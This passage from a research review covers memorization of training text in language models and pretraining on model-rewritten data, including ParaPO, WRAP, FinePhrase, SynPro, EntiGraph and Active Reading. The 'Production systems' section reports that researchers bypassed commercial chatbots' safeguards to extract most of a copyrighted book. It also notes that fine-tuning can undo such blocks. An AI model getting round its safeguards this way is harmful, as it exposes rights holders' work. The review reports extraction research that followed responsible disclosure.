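| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. In the most extreme case, Cooper and colleagues prompted the model with the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. Most of the 200 books were much closer to *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2 per cent even at the 0.1 per cent threshold.

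Popularity probably explains much of the difference between books, since people quote and repost famous ones. The seven largest models all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing lines that appear on many websites. But popularity can't explain why models of similar size differ on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had 49 per cent coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 per cent for a DeepSeek model and 6 per cent for a Qwen model.

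Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of the same size, although Meta trained them all on Books3. This need not contradict the dilution seen in the Hubble models. The newer Llama models' training data may have contained more copies of popular books, or Meta may have repeated its sources more often, but nobody outside the company can tell these explanations apart.

Longer prompts recovered more text, as in Carlini and colleagues' tests. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

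### Production systems

Companies add safeguards to their commercial chatbots to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They counted only long, nearly verbatim passages and recovered the following shares of the first *Harry Potter* book:

| System | Share of the book recovered |
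|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini or Grok. They also recovered almost the whole text of one other copyrighted book and two public-domain books from Claude. In most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books, they recovered 10 per cent or less of the text, even though they had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. The settings differed between systems, so the table can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems after that.

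Further training can also make a model output text that its safeguards had blocked. Cooper (2026) agrees that this can happen in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, citing an experiment that recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT. But Cooper disputes the main result of another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. That figure counts every match of five or more words, pooled across output roughly 100 times as long as the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could have revealed some of the wording. Cooper does not dispute the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, and published the criticism because people preparing lawsuits had begun asking about the 85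 to 90 per cent figure.

Short matches can overstate memorization because a model can sometimes predict text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the openings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.5 per cent of passages from its training data and for 1.8 per cent of comparable passages written later. About a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was therefore good prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.02 per cent.

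### What models reproduce when nobody is trying

Few people who use a chatbot are trying to extract its training data. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have overstated the privacy risk from verbatim copying of pretraining text, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. Nearly half of the 1,322 AI privacy papers they analysed are about leaks of training data. They think more attention should go to models that search the web and combine scattered details, and to memorization during fine-tuning, where developers make many passes over small datasets that often come from users.

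For private facts on obscure pages, their argument fits the Hubble results, in which a single copy of a text had almost no measurable effect. Someone curious about Odile Marrenby's health would probably learn more by having an AI system search genealogy sites than by trying to make a model recite her biography. Their argument is less convincing when they extend it to copyright, because the books most at risk are the ones that appear on the web many times.

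Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models copy their training data when no one is trying to make them. They used three models with public training data: the 7-billion-parameter Comma; DFM Decoder, which another team made by further pretraining Comma on mostly Danish text; and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The models wrote up to 256 tokens at a time, and a program searched the training corpora for matches. The table gives the range across models and corpora.

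| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Olmo 3 has the highest figure, and most of the long matches the researchers inspected in its unprompted output were code and coding exercises. Comma mostly produced licences, code and templated pages. Ettinger and colleagues had deduplicated Olmo 3's web collection in three steps, but the start of a long match typically appeared between 18 and 71 times in the full corpus.

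Duplication doesn't explain all memorization. Barmina and colleagues found that 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a match with text that appears only once in the corpus. They checked only for exact copies, so near-duplicates may have reinforced some of this text.

The comparison between Comma and DFM Decoder also shows how well memorized text survives further training. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds from the Danish corpus and a third from Comma's original corpus. When prompted with openings from the original corpus, Comma produced a long match 13.6 per cent of the time and DFM Decoder 11.4 per cent. However, the extra training was only 1.5 per cent as long as the original, and more training on entirely different text might have erased more of what Comma had memorized.

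All three are base models, with no post-training. The prompts also left out an important kind of ordinary request, where a user names a book or an author without quoting anything. The low figures for everyday sentences therefore don't show how much memorized text people encounter in practice.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

A developer who finds that a finished model copies too much can try to change its behaviour without retraining it from scratch. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) did this with *ParaPO* (Paraphrase Preference Optimization), which uses paraphrases to train a model that has already memorized its sources. Moonshot AI, by contrast, rephrased some of the text for its Kimi K2 model before pretraining.

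Chen and colleagues first tested a model on a million web documents and picked the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. A larger model paraphrased each one. They then trained the first model on the pairs with a standard method for preference tuning, which minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)]).

Here x is the memorized passage and y is its paraphrase. π(x) is the probability the model now gives x, and π₀(x) is the probability it gave x before this training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original than it was before this training.

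The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The web and book columns give the percentage of continuations that matched at least about half of the true text. The creative writing column gives the percentage of 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive words or word pieces) that also occur in the Pile, a large public corpus. The last column shows how often the model could recite the opening of a named public-domain book or poem.

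| Training | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Next-token prediction on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Unlearning the test books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO with memorized passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Training on the paraphrases alone did little, so new wordings don't automatically displace the old one. The model had to learn to rank the paraphrase above the original, and this worked best on passages it had memorized. Unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of chosen texts, almost eliminated copying from the books it targeted but hardly affected copying in creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying in all three tests, though none of its training passages came from them. It also slightly lowered scores in general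 knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and left the model almost unable to quote.

To preserve the model's ability to quote, Chen and colleagues trained another version, starting from the assistant model Tulu 3. Each example began with an instruction, either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". For the "Yes" examples, they reversed the preference so that the model learned to favour the original. They also mixed in ordinary preference data. With "No", copying from web pages fell from 19.9 to 7.6 per cent. With "Yes", the model recalled 27.5 per cent of the quotations, almost the same as the 28.0 per cent before training.

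Changing one word of the instruction brings the quotations back, so this version still contains them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its verbatim memory and learns when to suppress it. The evidence is weaker for the original ParaPO. About half of the second version's paraphrase training taught it to produce verbatim text, so the original could have lost more of its memory.

A failed extraction doesn't prove that a model has forgotten a passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to 50-token passages from books it had and had not seen. For some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was too high to explain without memorization, even though nobody could run enough attempts to extract such a passage. A developer could make the same comparison on a model before and after ParaPO. Until then, it is safer to assume that some of the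 memory remains and that further fine-tuning might bring it back, particularly if the developer releases the parameters.

ParaPO doesn't protect private facts either, since the preferred paraphrases still contain them.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse AI companies of infringing copyright, and courts disagree about whether a model's parameters can themselves be a copy of a work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two recent rulings. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. American courts have not yet ruled on this. Lemley and Cooper expect the law to treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is easy to extract, though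 they think this is unsatisfying policy. Lemley has represented defendants in some of the American cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

Haviv and colleagues want copyright judgments to depend on what a model produces, not on what it has memorized. They compare the model to an encrypted file whose key nobody has. Such a file holds all the information in a work but arguably isn't a copy of it. They add that in many extraction tests, the user supplies part of the work and deliberately tries to obtain the rest. Under either approach, a method like ParaPO could reduce a developer's legal risk even if the memorized text remains in the parameters. It would help less if a court held that storing the text is itself infringement, and developers would then have a stronger reason to change the wording of the training data before pretraining.

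## Pretraining on rewritten web text

Developers already rewrite pretraining text at very large scale, though mostly to stretch a limited supply of good text, not to prevent copying. A company that can afford to train on 15 trillion tokens may have far fewer tokens of high-quality web text. It can add lower-quality pages, repeat the good ones, or have a model rewrite them.

In the usual pipeline, developers select web documents and cut long ones into pieces, because rewriting models tend to drop detail from long passages. They prompt a rewriting model to restate each piece in a particular style. They remove leftover phrases such as "Here is a paraphrased version" and discard incomplete or very short outputs. Finally, they mix the rewrites with original web text and train a model on the mixture.

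### From WRAP to BeyondWeb

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced a version of this pipeline called WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). They prompted Mistral 7B to rewrite C4 pages in several styles, including Wikipedia-like English and questions and answers, and mixed the rewrites with the originals in equal parts. A 1.3-billion-parameter model with access to 85 billion tokens of real text and 85 billion tokens of rewrites averaged 49.4 per cent on eight general tests, compared with 47.3 per cent for a model with access to 170 billion tokens of real text.

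Maini and colleagues estimate that WRAP made pretraining about three times faster. That excludes the rewriting, which they estimate took about 25,000 GPU hours, roughly four times as many as training a model of this size. The rewriting is easier to justify for larger models, or when several models use the same rewrites. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues, 2024) replicated results on C4 and extended the method to German, Italian and Spanish.

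*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to build a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a rewriting model produced 1.9 trillion. It used different prompts for good and bad pages. The model rewrote bad pages in a cleaner, Wikipedia-like style. For good pages, it also produced question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages, and lists of facts.

Su and colleagues tested the rewrites by training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. One mixture repeated the best pages eight times. Replacing four of those repeats with rewrites raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.8 to 56.7. Rewriting the worst pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, the set of exam questions used in the Hubble tests, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suggest that small drops like this may come from misinformation that the rewriting model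 introduced.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, varied the prompts more. Its paper *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to fill a budget of 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model. Ten billion tokens of web text seen twice gave an average score of 45.5 per cent on 14 benchmarks. Twenty billion tokens of unrepeated web text gave 46.2 per cent, as did ten billion tokens of web text plus continuations written by a model. The company's own mixture of rewrites reached 50.4 per cent.

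In longer training runs, the benefit of rewriting everything as questions and answers levelled off, while that of varied rewrites lasted. *BeyondWeb* attributes this to diversity, but DatologyAI has not released the data, so outsiders can't check which part of the method is responsible.

### Ten passes or ten versions

Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares repetition and rewording more directly. The developers took an early checkpoint of Kimi K2, a model with about 1 trillion parameters, and continued training it on encyclopedia text in three ways. They then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

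| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

The best result came from ten versions, as expected from the biography experiments. But a single rephrased version repeated ten times gave about 70 per cent of the improvement, even though it had no more variety than the original. The rewriting model may have stated the facts more clearly, or put them in forms closer to the questions. Variety alone added about 1.6 percentage points, the difference between the last two rows, but the table gives only one result for each method.

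The developers prompted the rewriting model for different styles and perspectives. They split long texts into chunks and gave the model its earlier output as context, so that the passage would be coherent. An automatic check compared the meaning of each rewrite with its source. They rephrased each text in their other large knowledge collections at most twice, whereas someone teaching a model a small set of chosen documents could use many more versions. *Kimi K2* lists factual accuracy, invented content and unintended toxicity as open problems for using the method more widely.

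### Comparing formats in FinePhrase

FinePhrase is an open dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. Before building it, Niklaus and colleagues tested the main pipeline choices one at a time. Their standard experiment trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half original text and half rewrites. The original text came from FineWeb-HQ, the pages in a large web collection that a classifier had rated most educational. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model produced the rewrites from the same collection.

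The table gives the average score across 12 benchmarks. The web baseline is DCLM, another filtered web collection, which did best among the existing datasets tested.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ alone | 11.82 |
| FineWeb-HQ and textbook-style extracts | 11.81 |
| FineWeb-HQ and summaries | 13.01 |
| FineWeb-HQ and lists of facts | 13.11 |
| FineWeb-HQ and Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
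| FineWeb-HQ and condensed paraphrases | 13.17 |
| **DCLM alone** | **13.77** |
| FineWeb-HQ and tutorials | 14.30 |
| FineWeb-HQ and frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| FineWeb-HQ and varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tables | 14.83 |
| FineWeb-HQ and maths problems | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most rewriting styles add little beyond well-chosen web text. That is fair advice for a developer who could use DCLM, but it understates the benefit of paraphrasing. Plain paraphrases of FineWeb-HQ improved on FineWeb-HQ alone by about 1.3 points.

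The benefit also depends heavily on the source. Adding tutorials based on FineWeb-HQ to the original pages raised the score by 2.5 points, but doing the same with DCLM gave a score of 13.69, slightly below DCLM alone. Rewriting can thus make up for weaknesses in one collection without improving another. It can also make poor pages useful. Replacing half of the FineWeb-HQ text with tutorials based on the lowest-rated pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99.

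Most of the maths format's advantage over DCLM comes from one reading-comprehension test, SQuAD v2, where the score rose from 42.6 to 53.8. Scores fell on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with training data that happens to look like the tests. A model that has read millions of short passages followed by questions may get better at answering questions about a passage without knowing any more.

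### Choosing a rewriting model

A bigger rewriting model didn't reliably produce better training text. With the maths prompt, moving from the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 1-billion version raised the score from 13.80 to 15.31, but the 4-, 12- and 27-billion versions all scored slightly lower than the 1-billion one. The pattern was similar when the model trained on the text had 6.2 billion parameters, although the 12-billion rewriting model had a small lead. A more complicated prompt, which asks the rewriting model to plan before it writes, worked best with the 4-billion version.

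*BeyondWeb* found a slightly higher threshold. Training on rewrites by Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters gave scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2. Both results make sense if rewriting mostly requires a model to follow instructions, since the facts are already in the source.

The choice of model family mattered more in FinePhrase. Rewrites by SmolLM2 led to an average score of 16.55 across the four new formats (maths, tables, tutorials and frequently asked questions), compared with 14.49 for rewrites by Qwen 3. Yet SmolLM2's maths problems were worse. In an audit of 10,000 of them, 23 per cent contained no digits, and only 57 per cent of their equations were correct, against 79 per cent for Qwen 3. Given an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams to turn into a maths problem, SmolLM2 wrote a question about who he was and answered it with a short biography.

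Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's advantage to the variety of its outputs. Its 10,000 outputs had 1,897 different openings (counting the first ten characters), while Qwen 3's had 40, and 7,619 of Qwen 3's outputs began identically. The researchers call this repetitiveness "template collapse". The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways. For example, SmolLM2 had been fine-tuned on rewriting tasks. Its advantage also came mainly from reading comprehension.

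### Keeping some original text

Models trained only on rewrites did worse than those trained on a mixture of rewrites and original text. For tutorials, the score was 12.32 without original text and 14.30 with it. The gap was also more than a point for tables and frequently asked questions, but for maths problems the scores were almost the same (15.20 and 15.31). Adding original text helped most consistently with common sense and everyday language.

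Maini and colleagues also found that WRAP needs real web text, because models trained only on rewrites became much worse at predicting many other kinds of writing. They point out that rewrites are unusually clean, with few typos, odd symbols or scraps of web formatting.

The best proportion of rewrites may be more than half. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share from 10 to 90 per cent, using SmolLM2 as the rewriting model. The average score for the four new formats rose from 15.1 at 10 per cent to 16.8 at 60 per cent, then stayed roughly level.

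### Leaked test questions

Rewritten text could raise benchmark scores if it contained the test questions. To check for this, Niklaus and colleagues flagged any document that shared a run of ten words with a test item. They found an average of 735 flagged documents per billion tokens of rewrites in the four new formats, compared with 841 in the FineWeb-HQ source, so rewriting didn't add to the detectable leakage. But DCLM, the web baseline, had only 365, so the models that beat it trained on text with about twice as many flagged documents per billion tokens.

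Leakage probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. More than 80 per cent of the matches involved three benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where the rewrites did worse than DCLM. SQuAD v2, which improved the most with maths problems, wasn't one of the three. The audit can't rule out leakage altogether, because a search for shared strings misses reworded questions, just as deduplication misses reworded biographies.

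### How many rewrites of each document

Two 2026 studies examined pretraining with little original text but ample computation. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They then trained 300-million-parameter models on the originals and rewrites together, tuning the mixture and the number of training passes for each set-up.

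Kim and colleagues measured loss on new web text that nobody had rewritten, which avoids some of the problems with benchmark formats. The best model trained on the originals alone had a loss of 3.55. Adding more rewrites steadily lowered the loss to 3.41 at 32 rewrites per document, by which point the improvement had nearly stopped. The drop of 0.14 means the model typically gave the correct next token about 15 per cent more probability. They estimate that training on the originals alone would have needed 1.48 times as much text to reach the same loss.

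Joining the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" worked better than scattering them through the corpus. One method put all the rewrites end to end, followed by the original, which raised the estimate from 1.48 to 1.64. The other method cut the original into pieces and inserted, between each piece and the next, a model-written explanation of how the text so far leads to what follows. This raised the estimate to 1.80, and the advantage over scattered rewrites grew with the number of versions.

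The rewriting model was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the benefit may come from what it learned from other data. This matters most for the inserted explanations, which add material instead of restating it. Kim and colleagues use further tests and earlier research to argue that this knowledge doesn't account for all of the benefit, but they did not train a rewriting model on the 200 million tokens alone.

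### Rewarding faithful rewrites

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained the rewriting model itself. Their system, SynPro, uses two copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one to rephrase documents and one to reformat them, for example as questions and answers. Reinforcement learning rewards each rewrite x according to

reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence.

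A small language model scores the quality of the writing. A rephrased document gets a faithfulness score of 1 only if its meaning is close enough to the original's, it keeps the original's structure, and it is at most 1.25 times as long. For a reformatted document, a separate model checks whether the question fits the source and the answer is correct.

The influence score estimates how useful a rewrite x would be to the model in training. It equals L(x) − L′(x), where L and L′ are the current model's losses on the rewrite before and after some training on a reference set. A large drop suggests that the model would learn related things from the rewrite and the reference set. Whenever pretraining stops improving the model, SynPro updates the rewriting models, writes new versions of the original documents, and adds them to the training data.

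Yu and Xiong trained models on a tenth of the text that standard formulas recommend for their size. A 400-million-parameter model averaged 46.8 per cent on nine benchmarks when it repeated the same 0.8 billion tokens until it stopped improving. It averaged 50.3 per cent with SynPro and 51.2 per cent with ample fresh text. At 2 billion parameters, the model scored 58.6 per cent with SynPro and 57.8 per cent with fresh text.

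The reference set for that last result was FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. The influence score therefore favours rewrites that resemble such tasks, as many benchmarks also do. So the result doesn't necessarily show that the rewrites are a better source of knowledge than new documents.

Before SynPro trained its rewriting model, only 34.8 per cent of the reformatted outputs were faithful to their sources, and 57.0 per cent gave a wrong or unsupported answer. After training, 96.1 per cent were faithful. The judge in this test had also supplied the training rewards, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy it. A separate comparison of the names in each output with those in its source showed a smaller improvement, with the share of outputs scoring above 80 per cent rising from 62 to 76 per cent.

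To check diversity, Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents and their rephrased versions into eight groups by meaning. With SynPro, 99.2 per cent of the rephrased versions stayed in the same group as their source, compared with 42.2 per cent for the untrained rewriting model. This check can detect a drift from science to advertising, but eight groups are too few to detect the loss of a single name or date. They also measured how predictable the text was to another model. SynPro's rewrites covered more of the original text's range than the untrained model's did, but were still somewhat more uniform than the originals.

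### Lost details and new errors

Critics worry that rewriting removes rare content, and the prompts can cause this. The prompt for textbook-style extracts, for example, has the model focus on academic and professional subjects and ignore anything without useful facts, so Odile Marrenby's biography might yield a sentence about organ repair and nothing about her confession. Long inputs make the problem worse, so Maini and colleagues limited each passage to 300 tokens, and Su and colleagues split documents into short segments.

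Defenders reply that the original remains in the mixture, so a detail missing from the rewrites isn't gone, but it does become a smaller share of the training data. If four rewrites of the biography all mention Hobart and none mentions the faulty valve, the model trains on five texts that mention Hobart and one that mentions the valve. Feldman's theorem suggests that such rare details can matter for accuracy, and a single mention may not be enough for a model to learn one.

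Errors are harder to dismiss because a false statement can be repeated in every pass over the data. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their 1.9 trillion rewritten tokens for accuracy or fidelity. Changes can also help. WRAP's largest improvement was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected some of them. But a model that corrects a false belief is still changing what its source says, and it may also change a true but surprising fact.

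Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect such changes. SmolLM2 got more than two-fifths of its equations wrong, yet the models trained on its output had the best scores. Accuracy can affect the scores, since removing the faithfulness reward in SynPro lowered the average from 50.3 to 48.5 per cent. But a wrong date in Marrenby's biography would leave every benchmark unchanged, so a developer who needs the biography to be accurate has to compare the rewrites with the source.

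### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety when each new model learns from the previous model's output. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a model writes a corpus in which the story of the faulty valve should appear once on average. If each appearance is independent, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the story won't appear at all. If it doesn't, a second model trained only on that corpus can't learn the story or pass it on to a third. Maini and colleagues cite research in which generative models could lose much of their variety after more than five cycles of training on their own output.

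Rewriting avoids part of this danger because the rewriting model has the biography in its prompt and doesn't have to remember it. *BeyondWeb* therefore considers rewriting safer than asking a model to write textbooks from memory. Mixing in human-written text also helps, since each new model can learn directly from material that the rewrites left out. SynPro rewrites the original documents in every round, not its earlier rewrites.

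One FinePhrase experiment gives a small hint of what happens when a model rewrites text that a model already wrote. Cosmopedia is a collection of model-written textbooks, stories and blog posts. Training on Cosmopedia alone gave a score of 10.33, and mixing in tutorials that another model had based on it gave 10.36. The second round of generation did no visible harm, but the score remained far below that of web text. When Niklaus and colleagues mixed the same tutorials with FineWeb-HQ instead, the score rose to 13.88.

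These studies support a single round of rewriting mixed with real text. They do not test many generations of rewriting, and the protection from real text depends on people having written it. If developers' next web crawl contains many machine-written pages, some of the "originals" will themselves be rewrites.

### Better scores and verbatim copying

Most of these studies measure benchmark scores or loss on new text and don't test whether training text can be extracted from the model. Better scores are therefore not evidence that a model copies less, and some of the methods that raise scores could make it copy more.

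Adding rewrites gives the model more text to learn from without removing anything it could copy. The rewrites may also reinforce the original wording. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, a paraphrase by Llama 3 8B strengthened a model's memory of the original about 13% as much as an exact copy did. If that value held in pretraining and the effects added up, 32 such paraphrases would have about the same effect as four extra exact copies.

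The number of passes over the original documents may matter more. Kim and colleagues found that adding more rewrites to the mixture let them repeat the original documents more times before the loss on new text began to rise, and megadocs raised the best number of passes further. Extra passes help a model learn from scarce text, but in the deduplication experiments they also gave models more opportunity to memorize it, so a model can memorize some of its training text while it is still improving on new text.

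Training on paraphrases in place of the originals should reduce copying more than training on both, and a developer may be able to do this while still using human-written text. In FinePhrase, models trained on tutorials based on FineWeb-HQ scored 14.30 when the tutorials were mixed with FineWeb-HQ and 14.32 when they were mixed with DCLM, so the human-written half of the mixture apparently didn't have to be the text that had been rewritten. A developer could therefore paraphrase the documents most at risk of being copied, leave out the originals, and add other web pages for variety. However, DCLM and FineWeb draw on the same public web crawl, so some originals may have been in both mixtures. An extraction test would be needed to measure how much copying the substitution prevents.

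## Rewriting chosen documents so that a model learns their facts

Developers rephrase whole web collections to make a model better in general, but a hospital or a law firm may only want a finished model to learn the contents of a few hundred particular documents. Training the model further on the documents themselves works badly. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this on QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books with 4,609 four-option questions about them. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 39.5 per cent of the questions correctly before this training, and did worse afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on 1.3 million tokens of unusual text may have damaged the model's general command of English. They also suspect that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to use it elsewhere, as in the biography experiments.

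The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. A search program splits the documents into chunks, finds those most relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of remembering it. With retrieval, the same Llama model scored 60.4 per cent. The search found the right article for 99.6 per cent of the questions, so most of the errors came from poor reading. GPT-4 scored 86.1 per cent when given the whole article. A model that beats retrieval therefore does better from memory than the same model does by reading, but that is still well short of answering every question the documents cover.

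### EntiGraph

In Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, a rewriting model (GPT-4 Turbo in their tests) first lists the people, places, objects and concepts in a document. It then writes a text for every pair and every group of three items on the list, describing how those items are related in the document. Odile Marrenby's biography might give six items: Marrenby, Hobart, church organs, the faulty valve, the parish and epilepsy. That makes 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, so the 43-word biography would become 35 texts.

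EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens from QuALITY, about 350 times the length of the source. Training on them raised the Llama model's accuracy to 56.2 per cent without retrieval. This gain was about 80 per cent of the improvement that retrieval gave. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Plain paraphrases raised accuracy much more slowly, and Yang and colleagues stopped generating them at 38 million tokens. GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent without the documents, so its existing knowledge can't account for all of the trained model's correct answers.

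EntiGraph isn't meant to add facts to the source, so Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of why it helps. They treat the source as a set of V entities and suppose that it states a relation from one entity to another with probability p. A language model trained on the source knows only these stated relations. At each step, the rewriting model picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from the first to the second, it writes out how the first relates to every entity along the chain. After t steps, the share of relations that the trained model knows is approximately

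p + C × [1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ],

where C is the share of pairs connected by some chain, aₖ is the chance that one step covers a pair of type k, and μ(k) is the share of pairs of that type. With 100 entities and p at 3 per cent, C is about 88 per cent, so the source implies far more than it states. The formula predicts fast growth, then slower growth, then a plateau, because rewriting can't supply a relation that the source doesn't imply. It closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens.

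A real rewriting model can also invent connections that the source doesn't make. Marrenby's biography doesn't link her epilepsy to the faulty valve, but a model asked how the two interact may well make up a link. Yang and colleagues read a few of the books, checked a sample of the texts generated from them and found no errors, though they expect more trouble with difficult material such as research papers.

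### Active Reading

EntiGraph uses the same prompt for every document. In Active Reading, the rewriting model first proposes strategies for studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or linking a new fact to a familiar one. It then applies each strategy separately to produce training text. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the prompt in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a general one and one that describes the test the trained model will be given.

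They compared these with simpler methods by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 4 billion words of generated text for each method. They tested the models on 3,449 obscure questions based on Wikipedia articles and on FinanceBench, which has questions about companies' financial filings.

| Method | Wikipedia questions correct | FinanceBench correct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
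| Repeating the original documents | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test-specific prompt | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No further training, right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the model trained with Active Reading did as well from memory as the same model without that training did when given the right article. It fell far short on FinanceBench, where many questions also require calculation or reasoning.

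With the simpler methods as well as Active Reading, most of the 100 Wikipedia questions that Lin and colleagues checked could be answered from the text after 75 generated passages. The question-and-answer data covered the most questions. But Active Reading's texts were more varied, sharing fewer word sequences with one another than the paraphrases or the questions and answers did. Lin and colleagues think this variety explains the better recall, although they didn't test it separately from the methods' other differences.

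Accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply when the training set grew to 16 times as many articles, still under 2 per cent of Wikipedia. Raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and adding a lot more ordinary pretraining text restored it. Applying Active Reading to all 6 million articles then generated a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered 23.5 per cent of the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3 per cent, and beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 17.1. But 23.5 per cent is far below the 66 per cent that Active Reading reached on a subset of the same test when the training data covered only the relevant articles.

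### Mixing questions with documents

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared rephrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading and question-and-answer generation on the 265 QuALITY documents. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on up to 700 million tokens, written either by the same model or by the 70-billion-parameter version. Retrieval scored 65.3 per cent in their set-up, while each method on its own levelled off at roughly 62 per cent or less.

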